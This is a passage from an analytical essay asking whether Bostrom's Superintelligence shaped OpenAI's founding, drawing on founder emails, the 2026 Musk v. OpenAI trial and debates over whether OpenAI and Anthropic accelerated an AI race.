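These messages mix fear of extinction with fear of Google, but the two fears call for different remedies. A second laboratory that shares its work widely might help if the danger is that Page will control AGI. It doesn't solve the problem of a machine that nobody can control, which is Bostrom's main concern, and sharing the methods may make that problem worse. The founders did provide for that danger, with the safety board and a rule that the directors had to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. But they thought wide distribution was the safest course, and *Superintelligence* offers little support for that view.

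On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court documents wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk. Musk forwarded the message to the other founders. Sutskever agreed that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware if AI improved very suddenly and safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones. He answered that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to AGI, and that sharing the science was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup". The founders therefore understood an argument very like Bostrom's, but they had not designed OpenAI around it.

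OpenAI's statement of purpose is the closest match to the book. Bostrom proposed in his last chapters that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, and OpenAI's articles of incorporation, filed on 8 December 2015, commit it to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI could have borrowed this from the book, or it could be how almost any founder of a charity with global ambitions would put it.

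### Brockman, Sutskever and the other recruits

Brockman recalled on the podcast Cheeky Pint that he was not in AI in 2013. By the summer of 2015 he was looking for a problem that mattered more to him than his own role in solving it. He writes on his blog that he found one that August at a dinner with Musk, Altman, Sutskever and a handful of others. Everyone had brought ideas, but Musk and Altman had "a crisp vision of building safe AI" for humanity's benefit, and he wanted to contribute however he could. On that account, his immediate reason was the mission as Musk and Altman presented it, so if the book influenced him, it probably did so through them.

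Sutskever's reasons are harder to establish. He was a leading researcher at Google and gave up a great deal of money to leave. According to Local News Matters, a news site for the San Francisco Bay Area, Brockman testified that Sutskever would agree to come and then waver, before finally saying yes in a last-minute text message. The emails support this account. On 11 December, the day of the announcement, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word.

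DeepMind was meanwhile preparing large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI. OpenAI had offered its founding team salaries of $175,000, and raised each by $100,000 the day after the launch. That was still far less than the roughly $1.25 million a year that Facebook had verbally offered one researcher. Altman believed the mission motivated all the recruits, though they may also have wanted to work with one another or to publish freely. *Superintelligence* may have made it easier to staff a laboratory with a safety mission, because it had made the subject more respectable among AI researchers, but no recruit is on record as joining because of the book.

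The table sets the main events against the book's publication.

| Date | Event | Where the book comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hassabis warns Musk, who invests in DeepMind | Two years before publication |
| 2013 | Musk quarrels with Page (Musk now dates this to 2015) | Before publication, if Isaacson is right |
| Winter 2013–14 | Musk tries to stop Google buying DeepMind | Before publication |
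| June 2014 | Musk talks about the danger on television | Before publication, though he had talked with Bostrom |
| August 2014 | Musk's tweets | Musk recommends it |
| February 2015 | Altman's blog post | Altman recommends it |
| May and June 2015 | Altman proposes a rival to Google, and Musk agrees | No mention |
| August 2015 | Brockman and Sutskever attend the dinner | No mention in Brockman's account |
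| October to December 2015 | The founders settle money, governance and staff | No mention |

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after failing to win control of the organization, and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. He had donated about $38 million to the charity, and he argued that the founders had betrayed it by turning it into a business. The case came to trial in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026.

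Both sides had a reason to slant their accounts of 2015. Musk's claim depended on his having given the money for a charitable purpose, so he had a reason to stress his fear for humanity. Local News Matters reported that his lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Musk had long worried about advanced AI and had met President Obama in 2015 to ask for regulation. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, answered that Musk "never cared about AI safety" and cared only about being on top. The dispute over his motives could be key to the outcome, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

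Musk's account in court was about Google. Roytburg quotes him as testifying, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he also said Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time. The insult can't be the whole explanation, because Altman had his own reasons for proposing the laboratory. If the quarrel took place after May 2015, it also came too late to have prompted him.

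Altman also testified that the founders had felt no single person should control AGI, as OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports. The documents from 2017 support him. A draft share split for a proposed for-profit company gave Musk 51.2 per cent. Brockman and Sutskever wanted an ironclad agreement that nobody would have absolute control of AGI, because they had come to fear that Musk would gain such control, as he had feared Page would.

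None of this involved Bostrom. Field's list of exhibits, as of the first week of the trial, describes no document that mentions him or the book. The founders' published emails from May 2015 to August 2017 don't mention either one. Roytburg, Local News Matters and Ortutay (2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*) don't name him in their reports of the testimony.

That silence is only weak evidence. The lawyers picked exhibits to show what the founders had promised one another, and the source of anyone's ideas was irrelevant to that. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also sent the jurors out after Musk told them that AI could kill everyone, and told him not to talk about extinction again, according to the Center for AI Safety. Even so, his August 2014 tweet praising a book on the dangers of AI would have been useful proof that he was worried before he gave OpenAI any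 money, but he talked about Page instead.

On 18 May the jury decided unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk called the decision a technicality and said he would appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, the court never ruled on why he had helped to found OpenAI.

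### Was the book necessary?

The boldest hypothesis is that without the book, Musk and Altman would not have founded a rival to Google at all. The best evidence is Altman's blog post, in which he praised the book above everything else he had seen and repeated much of its argument. He proposed the laboratory three months later. A text he sent Musk in February 2023 suggests that the project also needed Musk: "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you", according to Fortune (2026). Altman was trying to soothe an angry former friend, so he may have been exaggerating, but Musk's money and fame clearly helped. OpenAI might not have existed if either man had been unwilling, so the book could have been necessary even if it was decisive for only one of them.

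The book is unlikely to have been decisive for Musk, because before it was published he had already invested in DeepMind to watch the company and had tried to stop Google from buying it. The argument that OpenAI would not have been founded without the book therefore depends on Altman, and in his email he gave Google as the reason for acting.

A weaker hypothesis is that the book strengthened or hastened a plan that had other causes. The timing fits well. Musk became more outspoken in the weeks after publication, researchers and donors took up the subject that winter, and by spring Altman could suggest a safety-minded AI laboratory to Gates and Moskovitz without seeming eccentric. The same proposal would have attracted far less support in 2012. But DeepMind's results and the general excitement about deep learning also encouraged such plans over the same months, and their effects can't be separated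 from the book's by dates alone.

It's also possible that the book only supplied language for worries the founders already held. Musk's shift from talking about *Terminator* to talking about "digital superintelligence" would be an example. The emails support this reading, because once the founders turned to practical matters, they discussed Google, pay and governance and made little use of Bostrom's analysis. OpenAI's portrayal of Musk in court would also support it. If he mainly wanted to be on top, he would have wanted a leading AI laboratory whatever he had read, and the book gave him a respectable reason for wanting one.

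On a rough calculation, whether the book was necessary depends largely on Altman. Suppose that without it there was a 95 per cent chance that Musk would still have been willing to back a rival to Google in 2015, and an 85 per cent chance that Altman would still have proposed one. If the laboratory needed both men and the two chances are independent, it would have been founded on time in about 81 per cent of cases. In perhaps half of the remaining 19 per cent, DeepMind's continuing progress would have prompted the same people to do something similar a year or two later. That leaves about a 10 per cent chance that the book was necessary.

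If Altman's figure is 60 per cent instead of 85, the same calculation gives about 21 per cent. Lowering Musk's figure to 85 per cent while keeping Altman's at 85 gives only 14 per cent. All these results are probably a little too high because the calculation treats the two men as independent, and Musk could have talked a less worried Altman into the project, or the other way round.

The remaining 90 per cent seems to divide into about 55 per cent for the idea that the book strengthened or hastened the plan and 35 per cent for the idea that it only supplied language. Altman's praise is warm and specific, and it would be odd if a book he rated so highly had influenced only the words he used. These are judgements, and someone who gives more weight to the emails could reasonably swap the two figures.

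By hastening OpenAI's founding, even by a few months, the book might have changed who carried out the plan. Sutskever agreed to join only on the day of the announcement, after wavering for weeks. Had Altman sent his first email six months later, Sutskever might have stayed at Google, and OpenAI would have started without the scientist its founders most wanted. It might then have achieved less, failed, or hired someone equally good, and nobody can say whether it would have been safer.

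The most useful missing record is Altman's correspondence from 2013 to May 2015, especially with Thiel and Musk. Evidence that Altman feared extinction from AI or wanted to compete with DeepMind before July 2014 would almost rule out the idea that the book was necessary. If he wrote in the autumn of 2014 that Bostrom had changed his mind, that idea would become several times more likely. Musk's exchanges with Bostrom before publication would help less, because Musk's alarm is already well documented, but they might show whether he had read a draft before he went on television in June.

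## Whether the book and OpenAI sharpened the race

Altman proposed OpenAI so that Google would not be the first to build AGI. By 2026 the two companies were competing openly with each other and with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. *Superintelligence* could have intensified that competition indirectly by helping to create OpenAI, if OpenAI then made every developer move faster. It could also have done so directly, because Bostrom described a winner whose lead nobody could overcome, and some readers may have concluded that they should try to win.

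Fast progress and racing are different. Developers race when they work faster or cut safety work because they fear that a rival will build powerful AI first. A company that works quickly because customers like its product also brings powerful AI closer, but it can still stop to fix a fault.

### OpenAI's bet on scale

For its first few years OpenAI was just a second well-funded laboratory with the same goal as DeepMind, and it trained AI systems to play video games and control a robotic hand. It had its largest effect by building on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Transformers are efficient to train on huge amounts of text because they process many words in parallel. OpenAI used them to build large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, and kept making them bigger. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters,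 the internal numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion, and could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each task.

Training a model a hundred times larger is an expensive gamble when nobody knows whether size will help. In January 2020 OpenAI's researchers published "scaling laws", which showed that a model's errors fell along a smooth curve as its size, training data and computing power grew. Anyone could use the curve to estimate roughly how much a model would improve with ten times the money, which made the gamble less risky for OpenAI's competitors as well as for OpenAI.

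After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's managers declared a "code red" and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved several teams onto AI, according to a New York Times report cited in City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. Google announced its own chatbot within ten weeks of the release, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and its head, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

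This comes close to racing in the strict sense. Google already had a chatbot when ChatGPT appeared, but according to NDTV's *We were working on chatbot too*, Pichai later said that it still had many problems and that people would not have accepted it from Google at that stage. ChatGPT's launch changed Google's judgement of what was ready. The chatbot's faults were mostly embarrassing rather than dangerous, but the same pressure would apply to a more capable system.

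### The departures that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who had led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, left OpenAI at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, the policy specialist Jack Clark and several others left around the same time, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic as a company that would put safety first. Musk says they had lost trust in Altman's leadership, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk is not a neutral source, since he had just lost a lawsuit against Altman, but a loss of trust would be consistent with so many people leaving together.

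Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round and Dustin Moskovitz took part, so two of the largest donors to AI safety helped fund another AI developer.

Anthropic had trained an early version of its model Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. Once ChatGPT was out, there was much less to gain by waiting, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. By late 2026 the three leading developers were Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the last two had grown out of the laboratory that Musk and Altman founded.

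So if the book was necessary to OpenAI, it was necessary to Anthropic too. This makes the book's effect look better if Anthropic has made its competitors more careful, and worse if Anthropic has only given them another company to fear. One participant on a discussion forum estimated that Anthropic's existence brought forward ChatGPT and GPT-4 and shortened the time to transformative AI by three to five months. Another objected that releasing a product earlier does not bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. The same objection applies to claims that OpenAI sped up AI development.

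### Yudkowsky's charge and Musk's admission

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". In his account, the people who built advanced AI and the people who feared it had a "nascent spirit of cooperation" before 2015, and Musk ruined it by shifting the question to who would own the technology. Yudkowsky thought the damage far outweighed everything else the founders had done with their lives.

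Quotewise, a quotation site, quotes a fuller version of Yudkowsky's complaint about openness. He says the problem was "that nobody knows how to build the thing", never that a secret elite might get hold of AI, so opening everything up was the wrong ideal. He also says there that OpenAI "came out of" a conference on AI disaster. If he means the Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015, that oversimplifies the origin. Altman proposed the laboratory in an email more than four months later and gave Google as the reason.

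Participants in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, an online discussion of the tweet, tried to work out what exactly OpenAI had trashed. One critic of OpenAI argued that it had encouraged the belief that researchers ought to publish everything, which would put pressure on a laboratory that later wanted to go slowly. The critic also argued that OpenAI had added a second leading laboratory, making coordination harder, and that by making the GPT method and the scaling laws public, it had shown other companies that there was money to be made. The critic conceded that more laboratories would probably have appeared anyway, and that DeepMind would have been just as much to blame if it had been founded second.

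Others doubted there had been much cooperation to lose. One participant had always assumed that the race was out of control and that nobody knew all the competitors. He or she asked why announcing GPT-3 was a worse escalation than DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Another pointed out that countries only "kinda sorta" cooperate on nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, and thought AI would be harder because it was cheaper and moved faster.

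The record from 2015 supports the doubters more than Yudkowsky. DeepMind's founders helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and Google set up a safety council that included Musk. But according to Isaacson's biography of Musk, the council met only once, at SpaceX, and Musk left convinced that it was not serious. A single meeting could do little to restrain a company with Google's money. The loss may still have been real, because even these small steps could have built trust, and the distrust between the leaders of the two laboratories made that harder.

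Musk now accepts part of the blame. In an interview with The Economist on 23 July 2026, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said that creating OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's later split from it, had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", though this had not been the intention. His admission is more believable than the same charge against Altman would be, because people rarely exaggerate their own mistakes. But Musk also said that "all roads lead to acceleration", and that one could be sad about it or join the club. This belief is convenient for the owner of an AI company. It also weakens his admission, because if AI would have accelerated anyway, creating OpenAI made less difference.

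In 2021 Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, repeated a suggestion by the physicist Michael Nielsen that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' worry about AI had been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up AI progress. Berger did not endorse the suggestion, but he thought the movement had hardly grappled with it.

### Racing without OpenAI

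Most of the ingredients existed outside OpenAI. Google had bought DeepMind nearly two years before OpenAI's launch, and it had the transformer, its own AI chips and more money than any start-up. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Google engineers described a chatbot called Meena. Google would not release it, so two of Meena's creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

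China also had its own reasons to pursue AI, independent of OpenAI. AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017 made a great impression there, and in July 2017 the government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, citing economic growth and national security. OpenAI had no language model worth copying at that time. ChatGPT later set off a rush of imitators in China, so OpenAI probably affected the timing and direction of Chinese AI work more than whether that work happened.

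It is unclear how long the delay would have been without OpenAI. The best evidence comes from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which traced nine models similar to GPT-3. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication, and Meta made one of equal quality freely available after 23 months. Because these developers could follow OpenAI's example, the intervals don't measure the delay without it. The study estimates that separately, with a guess that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months and a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months.

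The table shows how far apart the guesses are.

| Who is guessing | What OpenAI brought forward | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Pichai | The public release of a Google-quality chatbot | "A few months" |
| The author of the Rethink Priorities study | DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models | 6 months (1 to 18) |
| A sceptical blog reader | Anything in AI | At most 12 months |
| A critic of OpenAI on a discussion forum | A system like ChatGPT | 3 to 7 years |

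Pichai has an obvious reason to give a low figure, since a high one would mean that Google had been years behind under him. Google had also announced a capable successor to Meena in May 2021 and was still keeping it from the public eighteen months later. DeepMind similarly finished training Gopher in December 2020 and published a year later, partly because it wanted to understand the harms first. The diffusion study estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner. Without OpenAI, companies that were in no hurry to sell the technology might have kept it in-house for some time.

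The critic's figure of three to seven years rests on the argument that few organisations could have made OpenAI's bet and fewer would have wanted to. Meena and Gopher are evidence against the upper end, but they don't rule it out, because Google's researchers had read about GPT-2 before they described Meena and about GPT-3 before they trained Gopher.

Without OpenAI, a popular chatbot of ChatGPT's quality would plausibly have arrived six months to three years later, with about eighteen months as the best guess. The delay to the systems of 2026 would be shorter, perhaps nine months, because developers who started later would have had better chips and could have spent faster. If OpenAI brought today's AI forward by nine months, and there was about a 10 per cent chance that the book was necessary to OpenAI, the book's expected contribution through OpenAI is a little under one month. If OpenAI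 brought it forward by five years, the expected contribution is six months. Both figures average over two cases, a large effect if the book was necessary and little or none if it wasn't.

### Whether an earlier start left less time to prepare

Bringing AI forward is bad for safety only if it leaves less time for useful preparation. The critic who guessed three to seven years also described two simplified worlds. In one, the price of computing power alone determines when AGI arrives, so OpenAI's early spending produces GPT-3 and ChatGPT sooner without moving the final date, and researchers get extra years to study the intermediate systems. In the other, progress depends on ideas that somebody has to discover and test, so every idea OpenAI tested early brings AGI closer. The critic thought the real world was nearer to the second and concluded that OpenAI had mostly done harm.

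The first world is also less comforting because its argument takes the supply of computing power as fixed. ChatGPT led investors to pay for enormous data centres, and that spending speeds up AI even if ideas don't matter at all.

A reply to the critic counted useful preparation time from the arrival of language models. Before then, researchers often pictured advanced AI as something like a conventional program that pursued a goal with perfect literalness. If much of the work based on that picture led nowhere, the years before GPT-3 were worth little, and useful preparation began only when researchers had something realistic to experiment on. If OpenAI brought language models forward by two years and superintelligence by one, the period of useful preparation would be a year longer. If superintelligence instead follows language models by a fixed interval, both dates move together and the length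 of that period doesn't change.

OpenAI defends itself along similar lines. Its anniversary essay, *Ten years*, calls the early decision to release systems to the public, so that society and the technology could "co-evolve", one of the company's best. A company can be expected to praise its own business model, but some people outside OpenAI agreed. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch wrote in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* that OpenAI had reduced existential risk overall, mainly because its helpful but fallible products let people discuss AI in concrete terms. The jump in British and American concern after ChatGPT fits that argument, but another company's chatbot might have had the same effect a year or two later.

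*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* goes furthest in this direction. It imagines a world in which nobody took superintelligence seriously and neither DeepMind nor OpenAI existed. In that world, large models appear years later, as dull office software. When companies finally discover how well scaling works, cheap, powerful hardware is already available, so progress is more sudden and there is almost no safety research to draw on. The essay concedes that none of this is evidence, and its scenario removes far more than Bostrom's book. Still, the usual assumption that a world without OpenAI would have been slower and equally careful is no better supported.

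### A prize worth racing for

The book could also have sharpened the race without the involvement of any particular company. Someone who believes that the first superintelligence could bring a decisive strategic advantage has strong reasons both to be careful and to build it first.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two reasons interact. Two equally capable laboratories each decide whether to be careful or to skimp on safety. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first. If only one skimps, it has an 80 per cent chance. The winner causes a catastrophe with 5 per cent probability if it was careful and 15 per cent if it skimped. First place is worth 100 if there is no catastrophe, and both laboratories get nothing if there is one. The table gives a laboratory's average result when second place is worth nothing, because the winner takes everything,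 and when it is worth 80.

| Laboratory's choice | Rival's choice | Second place worth 0 | Second place worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 47.5 | 85.5 |
| Skimps | Careful | 68 | 83.2 |
| Careful | Skimps | 19 | 73.4 |
| Skimps | Skimps | 42.5 | 76.5 |

When the winner takes everything, each laboratory does better to skimp on safety whatever its rival does, and both end up worse off than if both had been careful. When second place is nearly as good as first, a laboratory does best to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, and to skimp if it expects its rival to skimp. A smaller advantage to winning therefore makes restraint possible, but the laboratories also need some trust in each other, which Yudkowsky accused OpenAI of destroying.

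The value of second place is partly a matter of opinion. Musk thought that a Google victory might be almost as bad as extinction, because Page did not mind the idea of machines replacing people. To someone who sees a rival's victory that way, second place is worth almost nothing. Musk and Altman later came to see each other similarly. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023), written when Musk had just launched xAI, described two men who agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were competing to build it for that reason.

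The fullest version of this criticism is *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay by O'Sullivan that the magazine Noema published in December 2025. It argues that Bostrom turned "fringe internet philosophy into mainstream discourse" by organising scattered fears into something that looked like a science. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks companies then found the fears useful. Each could point to a less careful competitor and claim that safety required moving faster. Governments made the same argument about China, on the theory that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world permanently. O'Sullivan adds that a company that says it is building humanity's last invention can raise money without showing ordinary profits, and that concern about extinction distracts regulators from surveillance, biased algorithms and the treatment of warehouse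 workers.

Parts of this are easy to confirm. Altman's 2015 case for developing advanced AI before Google is a small-scale example of O'Sullivan's pattern. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in a widely read series of essays that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that the United States therefore had to keep its lead over China. The idea of a decisive advantage is recognisably Bostrom's, although he had not drawn that conclusion from it.

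But O'Sullivan also argues that the race is about profit, and the two claims are in tension. The main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board was gone. If money and loyalty prevailed whenever they conflicted with the mission, money would probably have produced a race without the book. Talk of superintelligence might have changed how executives justified their decisions more than what they decided.

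Google is a useful test because it races hard even though its chief executive denies that AI will have a single winner. In May 2025 Sundar Pichai expected all the major technology companies to do well out of AI, according to *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won't be just one winner* (Lake, 2025). Google was fighting an antitrust case at the time, so it had good reason to describe a crowded market. Even so, ordinary competition for customers explains its behaviour after ChatGPT well enough. Politicians did not need Bostrom to see AI as a prize either. Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and leaders have long said such things about new weapons.

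O'Sullivan does not put all the blame on Bostrom. O'Sullivan calls the book's framework rigorous and attributes the trouble to how easily such ideas "become distorted" once companies and politicians take them up. How much that excuses Bostrom depends on whether the book warned against the distortion.

### What the book says about racing

Bostrom discusses the race at some length in the book's chapter on strategy. He describes several teams competing to build superintelligence, where any resources a team puts into safety can't go toward speed. Unless the teams reach an agreement that everyone can enforce, each may cut its precautions to the minimum. Fear of being overtaken is enough to cause a race, so a single project could rush even if it had no competitors.

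Bostrom drew on a mathematical model he had developed with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman at FHI. In the model, additional teams or hostility between teams can make a catastrophe more likely. The three researchers were surprised to find that the danger also rises when teams know more about one another's progress. A team that knows it is slightly behind will take a risk to catch up, while a team that is unsure of its position has less reason to. In the argument over OpenAI's openness, one participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's tweet defended publishing by comparing it to nuclear treaties, which depend on each side being able to check the other's weapons. In the model, such knowledge is dangerous unless there is also a treaty.

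Bostrom's remedy was collaboration, preferably early, while nobody knows who is ahead and everyone would gain from a promise to share. The book proposes a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should serve all of humanity and widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom thought it could begin as a voluntary moral commitment and later become law. For example, a company might promise to share any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, with everyone. Such a promise would leave whichever of the two laboratories came second better off.

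The book states the objection to racing plainly and does not tell anyone to race. But it also describes the winner's reward on a cosmic scale, and it spends several chapters on the decisive lead before it offers a remedy. It isn't surprising that Musk and Altman acted more on the lead than on the remedy, because the lead is a prediction about technology that a reader can act on alone, while the remedy requires competitors to trust one another. They may, though, have taken both ideas from conversation and common sense.

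### From the openness paper to OpenAI's charter

After OpenAI's launch, Bostrom returned to the subject in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (*Global Policy*, 2017), which separates several kinds of openness. Sharing safety methods and being open about one's goals looked good in both the short and the long run. Sharing code and scientific results looked good in the short run, but could tighten the competition just when advanced AI arrived. A developer with a two-year lead can spend a year on safety and still finish first. If it has published everything, its rivals may be only weeks behind, and it will lose the race if it takes any precaution that requires longer than that. Bostrom did not conclude that openness was bad overall. It could also prevent a small group from keeping the benefits of AI to itself, and people alive today have more to gain from faster AI development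 than future generations do.

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, is much closer to this view than the company's original announcement was. In it, OpenAI expects safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, but promises to keep sharing safety research. OpenAI also worries that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter also states that OpenAI's primary duty is to humanity.

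The resemblance to Bostrom is strong, but how it came about is uncertain. Sutskever had already agreed in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it approached AGI, and by 2018 several of its staff had been thinking about these problems for years. The charter also states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge" of the technology to influence what happens with AGI, a claim that is not part of Bostrom's argument. That gives OpenAI a reason to keep up with the leaders, which is in tension with its promise to stop.

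The promises have constrained OpenAI very little where keeping them would have hurt its business. The company did publish less, as one clause provided, but this already suited its commercial interests. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. It has not stopped competing under the clause about helping a rival. By July 2026 Musk considered Anthropic the leader in AI, and Anthropic at least describes itself as a safety-conscious project. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to AGI. It came closest to acting on the clause during the crisis of November 2023, when, according to press reports, its board asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined, and three of the board's four members soon lost their seats.

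The common good principle did somewhat better for a while. When OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment and assigned anything beyond that to the non-profit. Bostrom had suggested a similar rule for windfall profits, with a different ceiling. OpenAI abolished the cap in its restructuring of October 2025, but the non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the directors. The firmest remaining restriction came from the attorney general of Delaware, who accepted the restructuring on the condition that the company's directors consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security.

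Musk has since come to support something like the cooperation that Yudkowsky accused him of destroying. In the Economist interview, he backed Hassabis's proposal for a regulator run jointly by government and industry. He also suggested that the heads of the leading companies talk every week or two, and that each company let its competitors examine a new model for a week or two before release, since rivals have a strong incentive to find faults.

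## Who else would have raised the alarm, and when

Before Bostrom's book went on sale, Yudkowsky had warned about superintelligent machines in his essays, a documentary-maker in a popular book, and Stephen Hawking and three other scientists in a newspaper article. Two new institutes were also promoting the case for worry. Any of these might have persuaded some of the people whom *Superintelligence* persuaded. But a rich programmer, a professor of computer science and a newspaper reader trust different messengers, so a warning that could have replaced Bostrom's for one of them might not have persuaded the others.

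### Yudkowsky's essays

Yudkowsky's writing had its greatest success with wealthy technologists. In 2007 Jaan Tallinn, who had sold his Skype shares and was looking for something to do, came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity". According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he found more than 1,000 other articles and posts by Yudkowsky, wrote a program to collect them for his phone, and spent most of a year reading them. He then met Yudkowsky for four hours in a Californian café and gave $5,000 to the institute that became MIRI. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000 and FHI more than $310,000. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018), he recalls being convinced by I. J. Good's idea of a self-improving machine, which Yudkowsky had explained very clearly.

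The essays also reached people who were building AI. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders. So when DeepMind's Hassabis warned Musk about AI in 2012, he may have been passing on some of Yudkowsky's worries.

The money that followed was modest. Thiel's foundation gave MIRI $1.6 million, and its gifts and Tallinn's together came to about $2.2 million over a decade, less than a quarter of Musk's single gift to FLI. The essays also had little standing among AI researchers, and a professor running a laboratory was unlikely to spend most of a year reading a self-taught theorist's blog.

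Tallinn's fame could make up for some of that. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, and told him that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people that AI was dangerous. Price had heard the arguments many times, but by Tallinn's account he began to take them seriously because someone with a reputation for practical work in software did. So Yudkowsky's ideas could reach a leading university without Bostrom's book, but winning over one philosopher took four years and a chance meeting.

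### Russell, Hawking and Tegmark

Stuart Russell was far better placed to persuade AI researchers, and he had been thinking about the question since the 1990s. Chace notes in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk* that the last chapter of Russell's textbook was called "What if we succeed?" In the late 1990s, Russell ran a workshop on the field's long-term effects and came away thinking that most of his colleagues weren't interested.

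Four months before *Superintelligence* came out, Stuart Russell explained his views to GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose staff were then investigating AI. According to GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he thought AI risks already needed attention because progress had sped up and companies could earn billions from small improvements. He said his colleagues avoided the subject because they associated it with science fiction and with a fringe that usually lacked strong technical credentials, took warnings as attacks on their field, and had more immediate projects to finish.

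Russell thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying the problem. He suggested that about a dozen researchers go on a retreat for a week or two. They would probably then need a few years to publish a framework and some useful results, and government science agencies would be likely to pay for a full programme only after those were published.

Russell became worried without the book, but he had already learned from Bostrom. He cited Bostrom's example of a machine that pursues its goal of making paperclips to disastrous lengths, and he recommended that GiveWell talk to Bostrom. Without the book, Russell would still have had Bostrom's papers and would probably have kept speaking out.

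Hawking brought fame to the warnings about AI. In May 2014, he, Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used the release of the film *Transcendence* to ask in an article why so few people were preparing for AI. They compared this to learning that aliens would arrive in a few decades and replying only that we'd leave the lights on. They wrote that the effects of AI would depend in the short run on who controlled it, and in the long run on whether it could be controlled at all. The full text, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, is well under a thousand words long. It mentions Good's idea of self-improving machines, but it doesn't explain why a machine's goals would be hard to get right or what researchers could do about it.

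Accounts of the article's impact differ. BioEdge's *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?* reported that it drew only modest attention, although two major publications had carried it. The Daily Dot complained about eye-catching headlines that made the authors sound more certain of disaster than they were. Both could be right, since a headline about Hawking and the end of the world can spread widely and be forgotten within days.

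The same scientists later wrote books of their own. Tegmark (2013), *Life As We Know It*, already complained that people were too complacent about losing life on Earth, but his book *Life 3.0* appeared only in August 2017. Russell's *Human Compatible* followed in October 2019. It argues against giving machines fixed objectives, an idea that *AI and Uncertainty* traces to a ride on the Paris Metro one winter evening in 2014. The ride could have been before or after Bostrom's book came out.

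Without *Superintelligence*, readers would have waited about three more years for a book on the subject by a well-known scientist and five for one by a leading AI researcher. Either author might have written sooner if nobody else had written such a book. But Tegmark might also have found publishers less interested, since Bostrom had shown by 2017 that such books could sell.

### The Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute

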